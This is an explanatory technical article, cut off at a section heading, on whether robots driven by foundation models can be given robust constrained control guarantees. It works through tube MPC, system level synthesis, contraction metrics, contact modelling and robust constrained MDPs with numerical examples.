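# Can robots run by foundation models be given robust, constrained control guarantees?

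## What the question asks

Robot foundation models are large neural networks, pre-trained on broad data, that plan for robots, interpret their sensors or control them directly. Robust constrained control is an older branch of control engineering that designs machines to stay within stated limits under every disturbance in a stated range. For some machines, engineers can prove that the limits will hold. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (May 2025), Kojima, Zhu and colleagues from the University of Tokyo and the Japan AI Safety Institute asked whether the same is possible for foundation model-enabled robotics (FMR): "When and how can we realize robust constrained control in FMRs?" They judged the question largely unanswered.

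They reached it by elimination. Robust control theory has two standard tools: robust model predictive control, which re-plans at every step and leaves room for the worst case, and H-infinity control, which limits how strongly disturbances can affect the machine. In the form that the survey discusses, both rest on a linear model:

$$x^{(t+1)} = A x^{(t)} + B u^{(t)}$$

Here $x$ is the state, a list of numbers such as positions and velocities, and $u$ is the control input, the commands sent to the motors. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the next state depends on the current state and input. An engineer knows them only approximately, so the guarantee has to cover all matrices within some range of the nominal ones.

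Kojima and colleagues argue that such models do not fit the robots in question because the robots are nonlinear and have high-dimensional inputs. Reinforcement learning improves a policy (the rule that turns sensor data into commands) by trial and error, and it can handle nonlinearity when a neural network represents the policy. Robust reinforcement learning trains the policy against the least favourable version of the environment. But this training aims to maximise a score, and the robot must avoid obstacles whatever the score. Researchers have begun to combine robustness with constraints, but there are few theoretical results so far. The survey's example is *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024), which covers only problems with finite sets of states and actions. Its authors have since acknowledged errors in its proofs.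 *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows by a counterexample that the property on which the earlier paper relied does not hold in general.

The argument goes from linear control straight to reinforcement learning, skipping a body of work on nonlinear systems. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a method for controlling robots from camera images, builds on earlier work that robustly satisfied constraints under nonlinear dynamics, provided the controller could read the state directly. The argument also objects to finite tables because of nonlinearity, when the problem is their size. A table has a separate entry for each state and action, so it can represent any dynamics, but ten possible values for each of the 59 quantities in one humanoid model already make $10^{59}$ states.

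Saxena's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Learning Generalizable Robot Skills for Dynamic and Interactive Tasks* (2025), describes the gap more precisely. Classical control can give strong guarantees but often relies on a low-dimensional, fully observed state, while the newer models generalise to unfamiliar settings but do not explicitly handle safety. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a forum post announcing an institute for the subject, also reports very few techniques for controlling robot foundation models, though its writers have an interest in the subject looking neglected.

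### Planners and vision-language-action models

Robots use foundation models in two main ways, and a proof of safety would look different for each.

A foundation model used as a planner chooses steps, and other software moves the robot. *Foundation Model Driven Robotics* (Khan and Waheed, 2025) describes an early example, SayCan. When someone asks the robot to clean up a spilled drink, a language model proposes steps, such as picking up the sponge or wiping the spill, and a second model estimates how likely each step is to succeed in the current situation. The robot then uses one of a fixed set of learned skills to carry out a step that is both useful and feasible. An engineer can examine these skills one at a time. The language model only decides which skill runs next, but a skill that is harmless on its own can still do damage at the wrong moment.

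A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs the robot's actions. It typically outputs a short sequence of actions, covering up to about a second of movement, and the robot executes some or all of them before the model processes a new image. Kojima and colleagues cite π0, whose developers pre-trained it on manipulation data from several kinds of robot and then fine-tuned it for jobs such as folding laundry and assembling a box. The network is the policy, and the only simpler components between it and the robot's movements are routine motor controllers, which turn a target position into a current.

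Developers now often sell both kinds side by side. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*, Google DeepMind's 2026 pair consists of Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA for anything from tabletop arms to full humanoids, and Gemini Robotics ER 2, the higher-level control system. Alibaba's June 2026 launch release, carried in Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*, instead presents a VLA for manipulation trained on over 38,000 hours of data, a separate model for navigation, and a "world model" that predicts future video frames so that a system can simulate a movement before making it. LG AI Research also cites NVIDIA's GR00T N1, Figure AI's Helix and a 2026 model from Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.

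Using one network to control many kinds of robot is commercially attractive, but it complicates any guarantee. The same command has different effects on a tabletop arm and on a humanoid that can fall over, so a proof has to be about the network together with one particular robot, however general the network is.

### One household robot in the language of control

For example, a one-armed robot on wheels carries a mug of tea from the kitchen to the sofa while a person walks about the room. The **state** is the set of quantities that determine how the scene will move next: the position, heading and speed of the base, the angles and speeds of the arm's joints, the weight of the mug, and the position and speed of the person. The **control input** is what the controller sends to the robot, in this case wheel commands and joint torques. The **observation** is the sensor data, which reveals only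 part of the state. A still image doesn't show speeds, the mug's weight isn't visible, and the person may be behind a door.

A **constraint** is a condition on the state or the control input that must hold, such as that the robot never moves while within 30 cm of a person, or that no joint exceeds its maximum torque. A **disturbance** is an influence that the controller does not choose, such as a fold in the rug or a sudden step by the person. The **uncertainty set** is the stated range of disturbances, sensor errors and unknown dynamics that the guarantee must cover.

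The guarantee depends heavily on the uncertainty set. Suppose the robot drives straight at the person at 0.5 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs half a second and 12.5 cm to stop. If the person may approach at up to 0.4 m/s, that adds 20 cm, and a possible error of 5 cm in the distance estimate adds 5 more. With the 30 cm gap the robot must keep, and leaving reaction time aside, it has to start braking when the measured distance falls to 67.5 cm. If the uncertainty set also includes a wet floor, where the robot can brake at only 0.5 m/s², stopping takes a full second and 25 cm. The person covers 40 cm in that time, and the threshold rises to one metre. The proof for the dry floor is still correct, but it gives no guarantee on the wet one. If the person's speed has no upper limit, no threshold is large enough. The "when" in the survey's question is therefore about which assumptions are weak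 enough to be true in a home and strong enough to prove something.

The 30 cm rule is itself an assumption. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary* (2026) points out that classical robot safety often treats constraints as fixed and definable in advance, whereas the hazards around a general-purpose robot depend on context. Thirty centimetres may be enough for a robot with an empty gripper but far too little for one carrying hot tea near a toddler.

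The survey's phrase "high-dimensional input" refers back to its account of multimodal models, which take in images and language. It could also suggest robots with many motors, because Kojima and colleagues call $u$ the "input signal" in the linear model just before it. A humanoid with 23 motorised joints has 23 control inputs. Leeman and colleagues describe the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, by 59 states, a count that fits 23 joint angles, 23 joint speeds and 13 numbers for the position, orientation and velocity of the trunk. A single colour image of 512 by 512 pixels, the size they use in simulation, contains 786,432 values. Linear methods easily handle a few dozen control inputs, so the number of motors would be a weak reason to give up on them. The obstacle is the images, which control engineers call observations.

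### The problem stated formally

Leeman and colleagues write the task as a single optimisation problem, which can make the survey's question precise. Time runs in steps $k = 0, 1, \dots, T-1$.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\pi}\quad & J(\pi) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k) + E(x_k)\,w_k \\
& y_{k+1} = h(x_k) + F(x_k)\,e_k \\
& u_k = \pi_k(y_1, \dots, y_k) \\
& (x_k, u_k) \in \mathcal{S} \quad \text{for all } x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0 \text{ and all } w_k, e_k \in \mathcal{B}
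\end{aligned}
$$

The aim is to find a policy $\pi$ with the lowest cost $J$, such as the time until the tea arrives. The function $f$ gives the next state, and $w_k$ is the disturbance at step $k$. The function $h$ turns a state into an observation, such as a camera image of the room, and $e_k$ is the sensor error. The observation arrives one step late because processing an image takes time. The set $\mathcal{B}$ limits every entry of $w_k$ and $e_k$ to between −1 and 1, and $E$ and $F$ scale them to physical size. The scale may depend on the state, since a camera may be less accurate in a dim corner. The set $\mathcal{X}_0$ contains the possible starting states, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains the permitted combinations of state and control input. The words "for all" in the last line make the guarantee robust.

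The policy uses the whole history of observations because it takes two successive images to show that the person is walking and in which direction. Memory can matter even with perfect sensors. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to decision problems with uncertain dynamics, credits a 2013 paper with proving that under general uncertainty sets the best policy may have to depend on the past. In the example, the mug's weight is constant but unknown to the robot, so how the arm sagged a moment ago is evidence of how it will sag next.

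Safety requires only the last line. A policy that satisfies it keeps the robot within its limits, even if the tea arrives late. Leeman and colleagues do not claim that their own solver is optimal. The flawed result on finite problems had the more ambitious goal of finding a policy that satisfies the constraints and is also close to optimal.

Each adjective in the question adds its own difficulty. A *robust* guarantee must hold for every possible sequence of disturbances, and there are infinitely many. In the braking example, the worst case was obviously a wet floor and a fast walker. In general, the worst case depends on the policy, and a change that removes one bad case can create another. The designer therefore has to choose a policy as if an opponent will see it and then pick the most damaging disturbances.

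*Constrained* means that good performance later cannot make up for a violation now. The controller must also look ahead. At 60 cm from the person and 0.5 m/s, the robot in the example is breaking no rule, but in the worst case it is already too late to brake. Reinforcement learning often uses a weaker kind of constraint, which bounds the expected total cost. Even if that bound holds in the least favourable environment, individual runs can exceed it.

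With *nonlinear* dynamics, an engineer can't calculate the spread of possible errors once and apply it around any planned path. That works in a linear system because the effects of separate disturbances add up, and a push has the same effect on the error wherever the robot is. It fails for an arm because the same torque error moves the gripper differently when the arm is stretched out than when it is folded. Contact is worse, because the force on the gripper rises from zero to a large value within a millimetre.

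*High-dimensional* states and images create different problems. A method that divides the state space into cells needs a number of cells that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For images, nobody can write down $h$, because it would have to give the colour of every pixel for every arrangement of furniture, light and people. Designers therefore replace $h$ with a much smaller learned model and must account for the resulting error.

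### What counts as a guarantee, and of what

Engineers and salespeople use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. A worst-case guarantee is a proof that covers every case in the uncertainty set. It has no failure rate, but it no longer holds if real conditions fall outside the set. A statistical guarantee uses samples to bound the probability of failure. If a robot completes 300 independent runs without a violation, for example, one can state with 95% confidence that its true violation rate is below 1%, because a robot with a 1% rate would complete all 300 without a violation with a probability of only $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. The bound applies to runs drawn in the same way as the 300, in the same sort of home with the same sort of people. A test result is weaker still, because it only reports what happened in certain trials. It is not a guarantee without an argument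 about how those trials relate to later use.

A single system can involve more than one of these. Leeman and colleagues prove that their controller satisfies its constraints if a bound on the camera error is valid, but they fit that bound to recorded data. The controller violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 simulated runs of a car steered from overhead images. Since the theorem allows no violations, either one of its assumptions failed in those runs or the software did not match the mathematics.

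It also matters whether the task is to design a safe policy, prove a given policy safe, or correct an unsafe policy while it runs. Someone designing a policy can choose its form to suit the proof, and will usually choose something far simpler than a VLA. Someone proving a given policy safe must work with a VLA that is already trained, with perhaps billions of parameters, and must follow its outputs through the robot's dynamics and back into the next image. To correct a policy while it runs, a safety filter checks each command the VLA proposes and, if the command would lead to a violation, changes it as little as possible. Kojima and colleagues pose their question under the heading of training before deployment, so they had design in mind, but their "how" does not exclude the other two tasks.

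Correction looks the most attractive for foundation models because the filter can treat the network as a black box. In the example, the filter would leave the VLA in control until the distance fell to one metre, then apply the brakes. This requires an accurate estimate of the distance. If the estimate comes from the same camera and is 20 cm too high when the proof allows an error of only 5 cm, the robot brakes too late even though the filter's mathematics is correct.

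## Keeping an uncertain system within its limits

The braking robot in the last section kept extra distance to allow for a fast walker, a sensor error and its own stopping time. Robust control calculates such margins for every limit at every moment of a planned movement. The usual method is robust model predictive control (MPC).

Ordinary MPC uses a model of the robot to plan a short way ahead, perhaps one second. It searches for the sequence of control inputs that the model predicts will best meet its objective while respecting the limits. It applies only the first input, then measures the new state and plans again. Replanning corrects many errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay within its limits. The optimal plan often runs right along a limit (the shortest path past a table leg almost touches it, for example), so a small push can cause a violation.

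*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes the common robust version. The planner first computes a nominal trajectory, the path the robot would follow if nothing disturbed it. A feedback controller steers the real robot back towards this path whenever it strays. With this feedback, and with disturbances of limited size, the robot can only stray so far. The engineer calculates this maximum deviation to get the tube, a band around the nominal trajectory that contains every path the disturbances can cause. The planner then tightens the constraints to leave room for the tube. If an arm must stay at least 10 cm from a shelf and the tube extends 3 cm to each side, the nominal path must stay at least 13 cm away.

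### A tube in one dimension

A single number is enough to show the calculation. Let $e_k$ be the robot's sideways deviation from its planned path at step $k$. Left alone, a deviation persists, and each step adds a disturbance $w_k$ of at most 0.1 in either direction. The feedback removes half of the deviation at every step:

$$e_{k+1} = 0.5\,e_k + w_k, \qquad |w_k| \le 0.1$$

Starting from zero, the largest possible deviation is 0.1 after one step, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three. It never exceeds 0.2, because a deviation of 0.2 shrinks to 0.1 and the disturbance can add back at most 0.1. The tube's radius is therefore 0.2. If the robot must stay between −1 and 1, the plan has to stay between −0.8 and 0.8. The correction uses up to 0.1 of the control input, so the plan must leave that much unused. Without feedback, the deviation could reach 1 after ten steps, and the tube would fill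 the permitted range.

H-infinity control, the other standard tool that Kojima and colleagues name, bounds a different quantity. It limits how much the system amplifies the energy of a disturbance, meaning the sum of its squares over time. The amplification factor of this system is 2, so

$$\sum_k e_k^2 \;\le\; 2^2 \sum_k w_k^2 .$$

Over 100 steps, disturbances of up to 0.1 have a total energy of at most 1, so the deviations have a total energy of at most 4. This bound alone would allow a single deviation of 2, twice the limit, if the others were close to zero. A small amplification factor is useful in an aircraft or a vibrating machine, but the calculation doesn't take the limit of 1 into account. Brunke and colleagues likewise distinguish classical robust control, which guarantees stability under bounded disturbances, from robust MPC, which also guarantees that states and control inputs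 stay within their limits.

So far the example is linear. Suppose the true dynamics also contain a nonlinear remainder of unknown sign, which is never larger than $0.2e^2$. A tube of radius $r$ works if no deviation inside it can leave it in one step:

$$0.5\,r + 0.1 + 0.2\,r^2 \;\le\; r$$

The smallest solution is about 0.22, only slightly more than before, and the plan keeps a range of 0.78. The difference between the two cases grows quickly with larger disturbances. For a disturbance bound $\bar w$, the inequality has a solution only if $0.5^2 - 4 \times 0.2 \times \bar w$ is not negative, so $\bar w$ can be at most 0.3125.

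| Largest disturbance | Tube radius, linear | Tube radius, with remainder | Range left for the plan, with remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.3125 | 0.625 | 1.25 | none |
| 0.32 | 0.64 | no tube exists | none |

In the linear system, the radius is twice the disturbance, so a tube exists however large the disturbance is. With the remainder, a wider tube allows a larger remainder, which requires a still wider tube. If the disturbance is above 0.3125, no tube is wide enough. At 0.32, the worst combination of disturbance and remainder increases the deviation by at least 0.0075 at every step. The real system's deviation might still stay bounded, since its remainder may be smaller than $0.2e^2$ or act in the opposite direction, but these bounds are not enough to prove it.

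### Why a plan that is safe for one second may not stay safe

A tube covers only the period the robot has planned for. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 0.5 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and plans 0.2 seconds ahead. At 11 cm from the wall, it can plan to continue at the same speed, because it will cover only 10 cm and every state in the plan is permitted. But it needs 12.5 cm to stop, so a few steps later the planner can't find a permitted plan, even though every earlier plan stayed within the limits.

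Engineers prevent this with a terminal set. The plan must end in a set of states from which a simple, known controller can satisfy the constraints forever, despite the disturbances. For the robot carrying tea, this set could be the states where its base and arm are at rest. The 30 cm limit applies only while the robot moves, so a robot at rest breaks no rule even if the person walks right up to it. In the one-dimensional system, the interval from −1 to 1 could serve as a terminal set around a resting point at zero, because the same inequality holds for $r = 1$ and the next deviation is at most $0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.8$.

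A terminal set ensures that if the robot has a plan that satisfies all the constraints, it will also have one at the next step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. After taking the first step of its plan, the robot can keep the remaining steps and add one step of the terminal controller. This extended plan satisfies all the constraints, so the new planning problem has at least one solution.

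Suitable terminal sets are easy to find for a wheeled base because it can simply stop. A humanoid cannot simply stop mid-stride, so its planning horizon must be long enough to include the steps that bring it to a stable stance.

### From one dimension to a whole robot

A real arm has no single factor like 0.5 that describes how deviations shrink, so nonlinear methods linearise the dynamics along the nominal trajectory. At each step $k$, they compute matrices $A_k$ and $B_k$ that describe how a small deviation in state or control input would change the next state. The tube must be wide enough to cover both the disturbance and the remainder, which is the part of the change that the matrices leave out.

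In Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger (2025), *Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback*, the combined error in the $i$-th state variable has the bound

$$\sigma_i = \mu_i\,\tau^2 + \bar w_i .$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest deviation the tube allows at that step, $\bar w_i$ is the largest disturbance, and $\mu_i$ measures how strongly the dynamics can curve. The one-dimensional example has the same form, with $\mu = 0.2$ and $\bar w = 0.1$. The constant $\mu_i$ must cover the worst curvature anywhere in the permitted set, even in regions the plan never enters, so the tube is wider than necessary.

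The feedback also needs to suit the trajectory, so it makes sense to optimise the feedback gains along with the plan. This is difficult because gains from different steps multiply. If $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the gains at two successive steps of a one-dimensional system with coefficients $a$ and $b$, a disturbance $w_0$ becomes $(a + bK_2)(a + bK_1)\,w_0$ two steps later. Constraints on such products are nonconvex, so an optimiser can get stuck at a poor solution.

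System level synthesis (SLS), also known as disturbance-feedback MPC, avoids the products by changing the unknowns. The optimiser directly chooses how much each past disturbance will affect each later state and control input:

$$x_k = z_k + \sum_{j<k} \Phi^x_{k,j}\,w_j, \qquad u_k = v_k + \sum_{j<k} \Phi^u_{k,j}\,w_j$$

The nominal state and input are $z_k$ and $v_k$. The matrices $\Phi^x$ and $\Phi^u$ must agree with the dynamics, which requires only that

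$$\Phi^x_{k+1,j} = A_k\,\Phi^x_{k,j} + B_k\,\Phi^u_{k,j} .$$

This condition is linear in the unknown matrices, so for fixed $A_k$ and $B_k$ the search for the best feedback is convex. While running, the controller calculates each past disturbance from the difference between the predicted and measured states. The tube's width is found by adding up the sizes of the $\Phi$ terms. In the one-dimensional example, they are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, which add up to 2, and multiplying by 0.1 gives the radius of 0.2. A nonlinear solver linearises, solves the convex problem, updates the trajectory and repeats. Because it adjusts the plan, feedback and tube together, it can accept a slightly longer route on which the feedback works better. VISION-SLS treats images as an additional source of bounded error in the same framework.

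Contraction metrics are the main alternative. Here the engineer looks for a way of measuring distance between states under which feedback can make any two trajectories of the robot approach each other. Singh, Richards and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Stabilizable Nonlinear Dynamics with Contraction-Based Regularization*, define the aim as follows, for a planned trajectory $x^*$, a constant $C$ and a rate $\lambda > 0$:

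$$\lVert x(t) - x^*(t) \rVert \;\le\; C\,\lVert x(0) - x^*(0) \rVert\, e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the distance between the actual and planned trajectories shrinks at a rate of 2 per second and a disturbance can add at most 0.1 m/s to it, the two effects balance at $0.1/2$, which gives a tube with a radius of 5 cm. One metric covers every trajectory in a region, so the engineer computes it only once, before the robot starts. Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger object that feedback fixed in advance can perform worse than feedback fitted to the current plan, and that computing it in advance becomes impractical for large systems.

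Singh and colleagues also used contraction to learn dynamics, which is relevant to robots that lack a good model. From 150 noisy measurements of a quadrotor, they fitted one model by ordinary regression and another that also required feedback to be able to track the model's trajectories. The quadrotor repeatedly flipped over and crashed with the first model, but completed a figure of eight with the second, grazing the floor once. They enforced the tracking condition only at sampled states, so it doesn't give a worst-case guarantee for the real quadrotor.

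### What the theorems cover and what the robots ran

Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger prove the strongest result of this kind for a measured state. If their planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, and the robot always satisfies its constraints as long as the disturbances stay within their bound. A second theorem shows that the system is stable, meaning that it approaches its resting point as closely as the disturbances allow. Earlier SLS methods for nonlinear systems generally lacked a proof that the problem stays solvable, because the linearised model is valid only around the nominal trajectory and the real robot is never exactly on it. Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger solve this by letting the new nominal trajectory start somewhere other than the measured state and tracking the difference as a separate, explicitly bounded term.

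The theorems assume that the dynamics are twice continuously differentiable, the controller can measure the full state, the error bound $\sigma$ is valid, and a suitable terminal set exists. The nominal plan must also reach the resting point by the end of the horizon. This requirement suits a landing rocket better than a robot that works around a kitchen all day. The kitchen robot's planner would need a new resting point for each part of the job.

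The experiments only partly meet these conditions. For a cart balancing a pole, which has four state variables, Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger implemented the whole method, but they estimated the curvature constant $\mu$ by sampling states within the permitted set. Sampling can miss the point of greatest curvature, so it gives a lower bound where the theorem requires an upper one. With a general-purpose solver, the cart-pole problem took 5.4 seconds on average at a horizon of 15 steps, far too long for a moving cart. For a simulated rocket with 17 state variables, they used a specialised solver that took about 20 milliseconds per step. To reach this speed and avoid a separate design for the rocket, they set $\mu$ to zero, left out the terminal constraints and dropped the term for the difference between the real and the nominal state. As they acknowledge, this relaxes some of the guarantees.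 The rocket still landed within all its limits, while a conventional controller that only penalised violations broke several of them and oscillated.

System size used to be a serious obstacle. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) puts the practical limit of nonlinear reachability analysis, which computes all the states a system can reach, at around ten state variables. Fang and Chou moved SLS to a graphics processor and restructured the calculation so that it no longer has to process time steps in sequence. For a simple car model and a horizon of 1,000 steps, the solution time fell from 189 seconds to 0.8. In simulation, their controller steered a Unitree H1 humanoid with 75 state variables and 19 motors between two obstacles, averaging 22 milliseconds per solution. On hardware, a four-legged Unitree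 Go2 with 61 state variables walked around an obstacle while the controller recomputed its tubes 50 times a second.

| System | State variables | Solution time | Linearisation error covered | Proof that the guarantee lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger) | 4 | seconds | yes, with sampled curvature | yes, if the curvature bound is valid |
| Rocket (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger) | 17 | 20 ms | no | no |
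| Quadruped on hardware (Fang and Chou) | 61 | within 20 ms | no | no |
| Humanoid in simulation (Fang and Chou) | 75 | 22 ms | no | no |

The tubes for the large systems apply to the linearised model. Fang and Chou state that they do not formally account for the linearisation error, and note that one could include it but the tubes would be wider. The effect might be large: in the one-dimensional example, the remainder added a tenth to the radius at a disturbance of 0.1 and made the tube impossible at 0.32. To save time, the controller also linearises only once per control step and relies on the next step to correct the error. That usually works well in practice, but the proof then doesn't cover the exact inputs the robot receives.

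Fang and Chou report that their method was safe in every run. In one comparison, a simulated quadrotor hit an obstacle in 6 of 31 runs under conventional MPC and in none under their method. If the disturbances were random draws, 31 runs without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 9%. The hardware test relied on a laboratory motion-capture system to track the quadruped's position, and Fang and Chou chose the disturbance size by hand. They give it as 0.02 in their main text and as 0.2 in an appendix. If the unit is metres, the tube had to allow for a shift of either 2 cm or 20 cm at every step. They suggest calibrating the disturbance from data in future, which would turn the worst-case guarantee into a statistical one.

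Nonlinear dynamics alone therefore do not rule out robust constrained control, but in each of these methods a controller computes the robot's movements from an explicit model of the robot. A foundation model could supply the goal or a rough path, which the controller would turn into a trajectory with a tube around it. The guarantee would apply to that trajectory, and the controller would take over most of what a VLA does when it commands the motors directly.

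### Contact and unknown objects

Carrying a mug across a room fits the assumptions of these proofs fairly well. Picking it up does not, because of the abrupt rise in force on contact. In the standard description, the gap $\varphi$ between two bodies and the contact force $\lambda$ are never negative, and one of them is always zero:

$$\varphi \ge 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \varphi\,\lambda = 0$$

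Friction adds another switch, because a finger sticks to a surface until the sideways force passes a threshold, then slides. At the switch, the dynamics have no second derivative and $\mu$ has no finite value.

The dynamics are smooth as long as no contact switches, so each combination of contacts can be treated separately. However, a fingertip can be free, sticking or sliding, so four fingertips have 81 combinations at every step and about $10^{19}$ possible sequences over ten steps. The tube makes this worse when it is wide enough to include both states where a finger touches the mug and states where it just misses, because the proof then has to cover both cases.

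Fang and Chou's walking robots are always in contact with the ground. Their planner avoids the combinations by fixing a contact schedule, which sets in advance when each foot will be on the ground, and the controller calculates with the resulting forces. This is reasonable on a flat laboratory floor. But if a gripper lowers a mug at 10 cm/s onto a table whose height is known to within 5 mm, the mug may touch the table up to 50 milliseconds early or late, which is two and a half control steps at 50 Hz. During those steps, the controller uses the wrong dynamics, and the disturbance bound would have to cover the entire contact force.

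Better contact models reduce such errors. *A Unified Complementarity-based Approach for Rigid-Body Manipulation and Motion Prediction* (2026) describes free motion and frictional contact in one set of equations, including the friction that resists twisting between flat surfaces. The model is fast enough for interactive planning, in tasks from pushing an object to using the robot's whole body. A guarantee would also require a bound on how wrong the model's predictions can be.

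Another approach is to smooth the contact model, so that the modeled force begins to rise slightly before the bodies touch. *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics* (2026) and *Certified Gradient-Based Contact-Rich Manipulation via Smoothing-Error Reachable Tubes* (2026) both study safe control with smoothed contact. Smoothing makes the derivatives finite, but a guarantee for the real robot must account for the difference between the smoothed force and the real one.

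The one-dimensional example shows why this is expensive. Suppose the system touches a surface, and for every unit of depth $d$ the contact pushes it back by $\kappa$ units in the next step. A common smooth replacement for $\kappa\max(0,d)$ is

$$\frac{\kappa}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + e^{\beta d}\right),$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper. The gap between the two is largest at the moment of touching, where it equals $0.69\,\kappa/\beta$. The coefficient of the quadratic remainder, which was 0.2 before, is now $\kappa\beta/8$. A sharper bend therefore reduces the gap and increases the remainder in proportion, and their product is about $0.087\,\kappa^2$ for every choice of $\beta$. In the example, a tube exists only if the product of disturbance and remainder coefficient is at most 0.0625 (0.3125 times 0.2). So even without any other disturbance, and with feedback that still halves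 the deviation at every step, $\kappa$ can be at most 0.85.

Real contacts easily exceed that. With a stiffness of 10,000 N/m, a depth of 1 mm produces a force of 10 N. This accelerates a one-kilogram gripper at 10 m/s² and moves it 2 mm in a 20-millisecond control step, so $\kappa$ is 2. Shorter steps help only partly, because the feedback also corrects less in each step. The calculation uses a single worst-case curvature for the whole movement, and a method that bounds the error more finely could do better. Still, it suggests that soft fingertips and slow approaches would help a proof more than a better choice of smoothing.

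The robot also doesn't know the properties of the objects it handles, such as their weight. Suppose the feedback in the example halves the deviation when the gripper holds one kilogram. If the object weighs two kilograms, the same force removes only a quarter of the deviation, and the tube's radius doubles to 0.4. If it weighs 250 grams, each correction overshoots by the full deviation, so no tube exists. Ho, Le and colleagues argue in *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (2021) that existing robust methods can handle only small uncertainty and require engineers to measure the system carefully first.

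A tube treats the error in the mass as if it could change from one step to the next, but a mug's mass is constant, and the robot can learn it from the way the mug moves. Ho and colleagues use this in a method with two routines. At each step, the first selects parameter values that agree with all the measurements so far, changing them only when new data require it, and the second supplies a robust controller for those values. They prove that the system violates its requirements at only a finite number of steps, with a bound that grows with the initial uncertainty. In 900 simulated versions of the cart-pole problem, the method performed only slightly worse than a controller given the true parameters. However, this guarantee is weaker than one that rules out violations entirely, and a single violation may be enough to scald somebody if the mug holds hot tea.

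A related option is to estimate the disturbance as it occurs and cancel it. Pathak, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) do this in *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* to keep a robot inside a tube around a movement learned from demonstrations. Their method does not need an accurate model of the motors, which is useful because most manufacturers restrict access to their robots' low-level control. It assumes that the learned motion has no sudden jumps in velocity. They tested it on recorded handwriting movements.

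Friction is harder to learn in advance, because the robot often discovers it only when something slips. Suppose two fingers lift a 0.4 kg paper cup, and the coefficient of friction is between 0.2 and 0.6. If it is 0.2, each finger has to press with nearly 10 N to hold the cup. If the cup collapses at 8 N, no grip force is safe across the whole range, and a robust planner will not lift the cup, even if the actual coefficient is 0.4 and 5 N would hold it.

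## Robust constrained decision processes and their computational hardness

The tubes of the last section need an explicit model of how the robot moves. Reinforcement learning usually starts from a more general description, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a finite list of states and a finite list of actions, which play the part of control inputs. For each state and action, it gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities together are the transition kernel $P$, or simply the environment. Each action also has a cost $c(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. A policy $\pi$ sets the probability of each action in each state, and its expected total cost is

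$$J_{c,P}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later costs count for less and the total stays below $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

A constrained MDP adds further costs $c_1, \dots, c_N$ and gives each a budget $b_n$. A robust MDP replaces the single environment with a set $\mathcal{P}$ and judges a policy by its worst result in that set. The robust constrained MDP (RCMDP) does both:

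$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{\pi}\quad & \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_{c_0,P}(\pi) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J_{c_n,P}(\pi) \le b_n \quad \text{for } n = 1, \dots, N
\end{aligned}
$$

For the robot carrying tea, $c_0$ could be 1 at every step until delivery, and $c_1$ could be 1 at a collision. The set $\mathcal{P}$ could contain one environment for each way the person might move. The objective and the constraint each have their own maximum over $\mathcal{P}$, so different environments can be the worst case for each. A person who stands in the doorway causes the longest delay, while a person who walks towards the robot causes the most collisions.

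### Budgets and limits

An RCMDP budget limits only an average over runs, unlike the 30 cm rule. Ignoring discounting, a budget of 0.01 on expected collisions permits a collision in 1% of runs. A robot that makes 20 trips a day could collide about 73 times a year and still satisfy the constraint in every environment in $\mathcal{P}$.

Discounting weakens the constraint further. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 50 steps per second, a collision at step 459, about nine seconds into the run, counts as only $0.99^{459} \approx 0.0099$. A policy that collides once in every run, but never before that step, would therefore stay within the budget. Engineers can avoid this problem by using fixed-length runs without discounting, but even then only a budget of zero rules out collisions altogether.

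### Rectangular uncertainty

How hard a robust problem is to solve depends on the shape of $\mathcal{P}$. In a rectangular set, the worst transition for each state and action can be chosen independently of the others. A mug's unknown weight doesn't produce a rectangular set, because a heavy mug makes the arm sag in every position. A rectangular version, like a tube, treats the weight as if it could change as the arm moves. This larger set contains every real possibility and many impossible ones, so a policy that is safe for the whole set is also safe for the real mug but may be overcautious.

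In return, the calculation becomes much simpler. With a rectangular set and a single cost, an algorithm can use dynamic programming, working backwards to find the worst transition and the best action one state at a time. Without any structure in $\mathcal{P}$, even calculating the worst-case cost of a given policy is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also lead to polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems that have no known ones, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP).

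### Why the standard methods fail

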